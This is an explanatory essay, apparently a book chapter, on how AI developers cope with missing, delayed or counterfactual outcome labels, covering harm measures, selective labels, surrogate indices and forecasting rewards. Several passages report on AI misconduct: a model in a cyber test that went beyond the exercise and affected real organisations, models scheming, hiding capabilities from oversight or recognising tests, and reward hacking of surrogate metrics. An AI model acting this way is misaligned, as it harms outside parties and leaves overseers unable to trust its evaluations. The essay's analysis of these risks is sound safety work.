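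Richens and colleagues propose subtracting expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the usual measure of expected benefit. They prove that systems unable to reason about counterfactuals will pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. They also use their method to choose drug doses, with a model fitted to data from a randomised trial, and find doses that are much less harmful than the standard choice and about as effective.

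The weak point is the figure for expected harm, which could be anything from 0 to 40% in the trial of the careers advice. If the developer gives harm a weight of one, the advice scores anywhere from 20 points better than silence to 20 points worse. Monotonicity would set harm to zero, but only by assuming the answer. A detailed causal model can also supply a figure, as it did for the drug doses, but the trial can't confirm the part of the model that pairs each person's two outcomes.

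Records of free choices may again narrow the range. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied when they decide for themselves whether to ask for the advice. Then at most 20% would be dissatisfied both with and without it. Since 60% are dissatisfied without the advice, it must help at least 40% of users, and so it must hurt at least 20%. Combined with the trial, these records would prove that the advice harms some users, although the trial alone is compatible with no harm.

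Some critics object to the definition itself. Suppose the assistant talks a user into resigning rashly, but a friend would otherwise have done the same that evening. The user would have been just as badly off without the assistant, so under the simple comparison the assistant did no harm. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead ask whether the action actually caused an outcome worse than some default level of well-being. Both definitions require someone to choose a default, and that choice can determine whether an action counts as harmful. Mediocre advice, for example, may be harmless if the default is silence but harmful if it is advice from a good careers adviser.

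Other statisticians doubt that decisions need counterfactual outcomes. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn (2023) argue that a doctor should compare each treatment's expected results, which trials can estimate, for patients with the same known characteristics. Nobody can tell beforehand which patients are of the "hurt" kind, so on this view the share of such patients shouldn't affect the choice. If Dawid and Senn are right, the careers assistant could learn what to advise from trials alone, and the blanks would matter mainly afterwards, when deciding blame or compensation. People who think injuring someone is worse than failing to help them will not be satisfied with this view.

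### Outcomes recorded only for the chosen action

Most data do not come from randomized trials. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether they come back and whether police arrest them again. When the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. The recorded outcomes are accurate, but the judge's decisions determine which cases have an outcome to record. The same problem affects the cardiac arrest patients in the first section and forecasts about steps that a company then does not take.

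Gaps in the outcome data do damage mainly because judges don't decide at random, but respond to things the data doesn't record. Suppose judges release young defendants only when their family comes to court, and nobody records who attended. The released young defendants would look very safe, and an algorithm trained on them would recommend releasing all the other young defendants too.

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while another releases 80. The lenient judge's 90 all have recorded outcomes. If the algorithm would jail the 10 of them it rates riskiest, 80 remain released. If fewer of those 80 go on to commit crimes than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison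 doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These comparisons can't extend beyond the leniency of the most lenient judges. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no such defendant has a label, and any prediction of what they would do if released is a guess.

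A lender can find out whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random sample of them and accepting some losses. A court would find it much harder to justify randomly releasing some of the people it thinks are most dangerous. An AI developer has a similar problem with a monitor that blocks an agent's suspicious commands. To learn how many blocked commands are harmless, the developer could let a few run, which may be acceptable for deleting a temporary file but not for copying the model to an outside server.

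### Situations nobody dares to create

For alignment, the most important missing outcome is what a model would do if it could cause a catastrophe. In one respect, this should be easier to find out than how a person would have fared in different circumstances, because a developer can restore a model to the same starting state and run it in two different situations, thousands of times if necessary. But one of those situations would have to include, say, real control over a company's servers with nobody able to intervene. The developer can simulate that, but if the model recognises the simulation, the result shows only how it behaves in simulations. Deception detectors don't avoid this problem, because they too have to be tested on examples of the behaviour that nobody can safely produce.

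Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that accidentally had real consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

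The 21% rate is a real observation, and more informative than another simulated one, but it can't replace the missing label. It describes one kind of hacking exercise under particular settings, and the harm was limited enough for everyone to investigate it afterwards. The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default, which is clearly the right decision and should also make such observations rarer.

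So developers have to argue from indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute call the result an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research behind each assessment, and each generation helps to assess the next. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it.

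Individual studies can be wrong in ways that reviewers miss. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice, and AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Human scientists also make lasting mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, such a mistake might not come to light until a dangerous system is released.

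### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also fail when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treats the papers as independent would think the risk is low, but it may be much higher if the theory is wrong.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose each paper reports a test that every safe model passes and half of all unsafe models pass. Before any test, we think the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Passing one test doubles the odds that it is safe, to 2 to 1. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability

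$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

and ten passes raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that all the tests rely on one assumption, so that any unsafe model that fools one of them fools all ten. Half of unsafe models then pass everything, and the odds after ten passes are still 2 to 1.

The truth will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose the tests are probably independent, but there is a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false, in which case every unsafe model passes all of them.

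| How the ten tests are related | Chance that an unsafe model passes all ten | Odds that a model which passes is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10% chance that a shared assumption fails | 10.1% | about 10 to 1 |
| One assumption decides all ten | 50% | 2 to 1 |

In the middle row, a hundred more tests of the same kind would leave the odds at about 10 to 1, because they would not reduce the 10% doubt about the assumption. Studies here have the same identification problem as ratings. The developer would learn much more from one test that did not depend on the assumption, or from checking the assumption.

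In practice, nobody knows the 10%. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to agents with the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and shared research methods. Some of these connections are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others can appear only when a larger group of papers is compared, not in any pair. Connections can also arise suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

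An assessment that needed only one decisive experiment would avoid the problem, but nobody has such an experiment. An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgment of which those are. Bowkis and colleagues also point to methods from safety engineering, where analysts map which pieces of evidence depend on which others. Another suggestion of theirs is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and combine. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so this method would preserve a mistake that ran throughout that research.

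### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers already publish assessments of this kind. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses eight main claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report.

Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. It offers four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, an examination of how the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic rates two of these as making such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". The overall judgement is stronger than any of these ratings, so it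 depends on the lines of evidence being at least partly independent.

They do share the assumption, stated in the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If that is wrong, the good record of earlier models and the good results in alignment tests are much weaker evidence, because a model that could hide its misbehaviour would produce them too. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. In March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised the problem of models recognising tests in its review of an earlier Anthropic report.

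METR also reviewed the August assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

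They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Relying on limited capabilities is a sensible way to avoid some of the shared errors, since developers can use tasks with clear answers to measure much of what a model can do. This evidence is not completely separate from the rest, because a model that could hide its intentions might also hide some of its abilities. The argument also applies only to the models Anthropic had by July 2026, so each more capable model weakens it.

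## Long-run consequences: waiting for the outcome or measuring an early stand-in

A developer can get some labels by waiting, unlike the outcome of a choice nobody made. If the careers assistant encourages a thousand users to accept a job offer, the developer can ask them two years later whether they are satisfied. With a randomised trial, the developer could also learn the average long-run effect of the advice.

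A label can come too late to be useful. The developer may have replaced the assistant several times by then, so the label describes a system that nobody uses. It can also be hard to tell what caused the outcome, since a user who is unhappy after two years may also have changed managers, had a baby and talked to the assistant forty more times. Harm may also be irreversible by the time anyone measures it. A user who gave up a generous pension can't get it back, and if an AI system causes a catastrophe, developers may not get the chance to build a better version.

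### Cluelessness about distant consequences

Two years is also an arbitrary place to stop. The user's new job will affect people they have yet to meet, and some of the effects will outlast the user. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of what we do, so consequentialism can't guide us.

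Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, illustrates it with someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. Both then arrive everywhere a little later that day and delay other people in turn. Some of those people were going to conceive a child. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so they have a different child. Everything that child does is a consequence of stopping to help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

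It would help if distant effects faded like ripples on a pond, as J. J. C. Smart believed, but the example suggests that they don't. Nor can we rely on good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose an act has $n$ independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The average distance of the total from zero is then about

$$0.8\sqrt{n}$$

or 8 units for a hundred effects and 80 for ten thousand. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another once all the consequences are in.

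We can still choose by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. If the two are equally probable, they cancel out when we compare the acts' expected values, and the act with the better foreseeable effects has the higher expected value.

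Lenman objected that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that its cover is red could be a half (red or not red) or a tenth (one of ten colors). Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be right. We need one to say that an unfamiliar coin has an even chance of landing heads, and statisticians use similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. Greaves thinks such a version clearly applies to the stories about the dictator, because they match so exactly.

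Greaves calls cases like this simple. In complex cases, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, charity evaluators rank the Against Malaria Foundation highly because the insecticide-treated bednets it distributes prevent deaths among children under five. Saving these children also affects the size of the population for generations, and this effect might be larger than the benefit the evaluators count. There are reasonable arguments both for and against thinking this effect is good, but they are not symmetric, so nothing requires us to give them equal weight.

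Greaves is more tentative about what to do in complex cases. One possibility is that a reasonable person should hold a set of probability estimates instead of just one. Giving to the charity might have higher expected value on some of these estimates and lower on others. A permissive rule would then allow either choice, so it would give little guidance. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical answer that people should settle on their best estimate and act on it.

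Other philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, holds that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world. An online essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, points out that what matters and whether we can track it are separate questions. The most useful reply for anyone designing labels is *Clues for Consequentialists*, which argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't foresee the consequences of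 a single act.

The distinction between simple and complex cases matters for labels too. In a simple case, the distant effects of two pieces of advice are equally likely to favor either one, so the developer can ignore them without biasing the comparison. Waiting to include them would mostly add noise. In a complex case, ignoring them could bias the comparison in an unknown direction. An assistant that persuades a million people to change jobs might make the economy more adaptable, or it might make employers less willing to train staff who will soon leave. A survey of the assistant's users could miss these effects no matter how long it ran, because many of the people affected would never have used the assistant.

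### Delayed evaluation

For effects that appear within a few years, the obvious method is delayed evaluation, in which the developer logs a decision, waits, measures the outcome, estimates how much the decision contributed to it and retrains the system.

The log should record what the assistant advised, which version gave the advice and what the user had told it. If the assistant sometimes picks between replies at random, the log should also include the probability of each reply, so that an analyst can later compare them as in a randomized trial. A missing detail is hard to recover two years later, but keeping every detail means storing intimate conversations for years.

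Online platforms have run far more experiments than anyone else, but they rarely wait long for results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, reports that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, although the platforms care about results over quarters or years. During a long experiment, some users keep getting the worse version. Conditions can also change. For example, a recession may begin or a different kind of person may start using the assistant, and the results may no longer apply.

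Some users will have dropped out before the outcome is measured. Suppose that half of all users are satisfied after two years, whether or not they got the assistant's advice. In the group that got no advice, 60% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer the survey. In the advised group, 60% of satisfied users answer but only 30% of dissatisfied users do, because many of the dissatisfied users have deleted the app in annoyance. Two thirds of the answers from the advised group are then positive, compared with half in the other group. The advice seems to raise satisfaction by 17 points although it has no effect, and surveying more users would not correct this error.

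If the developer asks experts to grade the old advice, hindsight can bias their grades, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A grader who knows that the new employer went bankrupt may think the assistant should have foreseen it, even if nobody could have. The developer can make the grading fairer by hiding the outcome and showing graders only what the assistant knew at the time, but the graders could have made that judgment two years earlier. It is better to record the outcome as a separate label and average over many users to reduce the effect of luck.

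Assigning credit takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 60% to 62%, by the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 9,300 users in each group. This assumes that the advice stays the same, but developers update their products. If a developer chooses between two versions every month, a user could encounter any of

$$2^{12} = 4{,}096$$

sequences of versions in a year. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the open problems of long experiments, because a measured effect may belong to a whole series of changes and not to any one of them.

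Retraining is the last step, and if each round takes two years, a developer gets five rounds in a decade. Each round uses labels for an older model's advice. Some lessons, such as asking about savings before discussing resignation, may carry over to the new model, but it may also make mistakes the old one never made. Delayed evaluation is therefore better suited to checking a few important policies than to supplying the many labels that training requires. For training labels, developers need something available sooner, such as a forecast or an early measurement.

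### The surrogate index

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, may measure tumor size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining several early measurements into one prediction.

Their method uses two sets of data. In an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and what the early outcomes $S$ were, but the long-term outcome $Y$ has yet to happen. An older set of records contains early and long-term outcomes for other people, without saying who was treated. Both also contain background characteristics $X$, such as age. From the older records, researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the average long-term outcome for people with given early outcomes and characteristics:

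$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. With $W=1$ for people who received the treatment and $W=0$ for the rest, the estimated long-term effect in a randomised trial is

$$E[\mu(S,X)\mid W=1]-E[\mu(S,X)\mid W=0]$$

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 4. If, in older records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading, the predicted effect on graduation is (5 × 0.4) + (4 × 0.5) = 4 percentage points.

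The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. The first is that treatment in the experiment was random, at least among people with the same characteristics. The second, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that early outcomes predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both datasets. The third and most contentious is surrogacy, also called the Prentice criterion after the statistician Ross Prentice, who proposed it in 1989. It requires that once we know someone's early outcomes and characteristics, knowing whether they were treated doesn't help predict their long-term outcome.

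Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the long-term outcome by a route that the early measurements miss. Small classes may build confidence or self-control, which affect earnings without showing up fully in test scores. Surrogacy can also fail without such a route. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that something unrecorded may influence both early and late outcomes. Savings, for example, might make users feel better about a job change both one month and two years later. The older records would then show a strong link between early and late satisfaction, but an assistant that cheered users up for a month would not give them savings, so they might be no more satisfied after two years.

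More early measurements usually help. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. This may work for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time visitors spend on the website would reveal some of the difference. However, Athey and colleagues (2025) prove in a later version of their paper that the two sets of data can never refute the assumptions taken together. To test surrogacy, researchers need at least some people for whom they know the treatment, the early outcomes and the long-term outcome.

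### When a better early result means a worse late one

Suppose that the careers assistant's developer surveys users after one month and calls it an early success if they feel good about their decision. In past records, 50% of early successes were satisfied two years later, compared with 20% of everyone else. A new, more encouraging style of advice raises early success from 40% to 60%. The predicted satisfaction rate after two years is

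$$0.4\times50\%+0.6\times20\%=32\%$$

with the old style, and

$$0.6\times50\%+0.4\times20\%=38\%$$

with the new one. So the surrogate index predicts a gain of 6 points.

But perhaps the encouraging style also makes users less likely to check the contract. Skipping that check does not affect how they feel after a month, but it lowers their chance of being satisfied after two years by 10 points. The true rate is then 28%, and the new style has lowered it by 4 points.

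| | Old style | New style, no other effect | New style, with the hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfied after two years, among early successes | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Satisfied after two years, among the rest | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Satisfied after two years, all users | 32% | 38% | 28% |

The last two columns have the same early result, so a larger one-month survey could not distinguish them. In both, early success is a good sign for an individual user. The new style increases early success but leaves users worse off on average, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

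The best-known case in medicine is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress the irregular beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The trial's investigators first checked that a drug worked on each patient's heartbeat, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients died on the drugs encainide and flecainide, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the early measurement as intended, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythms. Suppression of irregular beats therefore failed the Prentice criterion, because treatment still affected survival after taking that suppression into account.

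### Tests against real long-term outcomes

The surrogate index has worked well in some settings. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job training programme in California in the 1980s that randomly assigned welfare recipients to training or to a control group. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over nine years. Without using this result, the researchers built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had been trained there, and applied it to the early results in Riverside. For comparison, they also made a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

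| Data used, in quarters of a year | Surrogate index | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 24 | 6.4 points | 8.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large as it should have been. The programme's effect was largest early on and then declined. The index accounted for this decline because the older records showed how employment develops over time.

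The test was fairly favorable, since the early measurements included employment itself and the first six quarters count towards the nine-year average. The estimate also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data would be consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. When Athey and colleagues used the hidden data to check the assumptions, surrogacy held up well after six quarters but comparability did not, although the discrepancy was only about one point. They suggest building a library of early measurements that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several experiments, so that researchers evaluating the next job training program would not have to assume surrogacy without evidence.

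*Estimating long term treatment effects* tested the method on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. On average, it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual results are spread). The study suggests treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound, which is plausible if the early measurements mostly miss benefits, but the same assumption would have been fatal in CAST. The study found no sign that the bias was smaller when the index predicted outcomes more accurately in the older records, so a developer can't take high predictive accuracy as evidence that surrogacy holds.

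Companies have tested surrogates in larger numbers. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied randomised comparisons of product versions at Netflix, and concluded that the benefit of running more short tests outweighed the greater reliability of long ones. According to Sigerson and colleagues, decisions after two weeks would have matched those after two months in 95% of these tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to train a policy for targeting customers, much as an AI developer might use one to train an assistant. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on short-term revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

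The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' study mostly agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run, but the exceptions included changes to content quality. Facebook removed some of the quality signals from one group's feeds, such as those that demote clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewers watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but more than a comparison group after three months. A careers assistant that flatters its users is more like a feed full of clickbait than a typical change on these platforms. Also, the platforms' long-term goal was continued use, which is easier to measure than whether users are better off.

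The evidence on reversals is also selective. Teams usually stop an experiment early if the first results look very bad, so they rarely find out whether the results would have recovered. Even a surrogate that worked in past experiments can stop predicting the outcome once people try to improve the surrogate itself. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60. A team could send every user a notification on day 7, which would raise the first number without changing the second much. Training an AI model on a surrogate can cause the same problem on a much larger scale, as another form of reward hacking. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

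### AI tutors and chatbots

Education provides some of the best evidence on early and late measures of AI's effects, because schools already give exams that students must sit alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute maths sessions, some students practised with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

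Students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group but scored 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well as the control group on the exam. Anyone judging by practice scores would have concluded that both tools helped a great deal.

Practice scores normally predict exam scores because both depend on what the student can do. When students practise with a chatbot, their practice scores also depend on what the chatbot can do, so they no longer predict exam scores in the same way. Bastani and colleagues think students used the standard chatbot as a crutch and learned less as a result. The exam came soon after the practice, and the trial did not measure how much maths the students knew a year later. But it shows that practice scores can be a badly misleading measure of learning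 even over a short period.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues' trial at the University of Maryland is harder to interpret. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026) reported results for 2,379 students and 30 instructors. The researchers randomly assigned half of the instructors to add an AI assistant based on GPT-4o to their courses for a semester. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Homework scores did not improve either, so the trial does not show early gains followed by later losses.

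Bartanen (2026) reports in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those users had a single session. Across all courses, grades fell by an estimated 0.29 standard deviations. If the whole fall came from the students who used the assistant, their grades must have dropped by nearly two standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. Having the assistant may have changed how instructors taught or how students used other AI tools, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. The developer of the careers assistant could easily end up in the same position after a two-year trial, with a reliable outcome but no clear idea what caused it.

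The cause is even harder to find without random assignment. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, of an AI maths tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the more frequent users may have been more motivated.

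AI can also improve exam results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools designed by the instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), measured mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. So the effect of AI on learning seems to depend on how teachers and students use it, and scores on work done with AI are a poor guide to which uses help students learn.

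Less evidence exists about emotional support and personal advice, where there is no exam. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voice modes and to different kinds of conversation. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. A trial that randomly assigned hours of use could separate the two explanations, but it would mean asking some lonely people to spend more time with a chatbot that might harm them.

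## Forecasts as feedback

On the day of the conversation, a forecaster can estimate how things will turn out for the user from the advice, the user's savings and any news about the new employer, while a survey after one month can only record what has happened so far. Developers could use such forecasts as training labels.

Suppose the careers assistant drafts two replies to a user with a job offer. One urges the user to accept, and the other suggests asking about the company's finances first. A second model, the forecaster, estimates the chance that the user will be satisfied two years after each reply, say 55% and 62%. These estimates are the rewards, so training makes the second kind of reply more likely. The developer stores the forecast for the reply the user received. Two years later, the developer surveys the user and uses the answer to score and retrain the forecaster.

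The assistant learns from the predictions of a forecaster, which is trained on outcomes. The developer has to wait for new outcomes only to improve the forecaster. In the meantime, a forecaster trained on older outcomes can label as many new replies as the developer likes. Like the surrogate index, it can fail if new advice affects users in ways that don't appear in the older records.

### Why honest probabilities score best

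With the wrong scoring rule, a forecaster would learn to exaggerate. Suppose it believes a user has a 70% chance of being satisfied. The outcome counts as 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not, and the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 70% then has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain.

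A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance. If the forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but states $q$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $q=p$. In the example, the honest forecast now scores 0.21 and the claim of certainty scores 0.30, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

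The log score is also proper. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't, and the expected penalty is again lowest at $q=p$. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, the log penalty is 0.36 for a forecast of 30%, 1.61 for 80%, and infinite for 100%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen, and still be useless for training. If 60% of users are satisfied, always predicting 60% is calibrated, but it gives every reply the same reward, so the assistant has nothing to learn from. Suppose another forecaster correctly gives half the replies an 80% chance of satisfying the user and the other half a 40% chance. Its Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.24, and the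 assistant can learn from its forecasts which replies to prefer.

### Training on events that have resolved

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events, as long as the model doesn't already know the answers. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used news published up to a chosen date to generate yes-or-no questions about what would happen next in politics, economics and business. A separate language model with access to later news then worked out the answers. The training data of Qwen3-32B, the model to be improved, ended before any of the events resolved.

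The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecasts dated between July 2024 and January 2025 and answers due within days or weeks. The model made four attempts at each question, each time reasoning before it gave a probability. Each attempt received a log score, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the four.

Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, using forecasts dated February 2025 or later. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% to every question, to 0.179. A model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts by the untrained model gave 0.239, so most of the gain did not come from averaging out random variation. The typical gap between stated probabilities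 and actual frequencies also halved.

The answers to past questions can leak, however. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the inputs, such as an article with information from after the forecast date, from leaks through the model's training data. The second kind makes it hard to use this method for distant outcomes, because training on questions that took two years to resolve requires a model with no training data from the past two years.

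Live questions can't leak this way. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will be 84 or 85 degrees Fahrenheit. An AI agent must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The next evening the system looks up the answers and trains the agent with the Brier score as a penalty. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

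On average, the system found no answer to 36% of the questions by the next evening and discarded them. Some of the events in those questions had been postponed or cancelled, so the remaining questions were not a random sample, and a model trained on them might learn too little about delays. The agents could also read prediction markets, where people bet on future events, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up other people's estimates. Han and colleagues leave this possibility for future work.

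### Lucky guesses

Even an accurate record of what happened is a noisy label for the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening but doesn't happen. A forecaster who said 20% because they misread the question will score better than one who said 80% for good reasons.

Luck averages out, but it can take many questions. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves the difference by about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. FutureWorld has more questions than that in a day. The careers assistant could also collect 340 forecasts in a day, but the outcomes might not be independent, since one recession could worsen them for most users.

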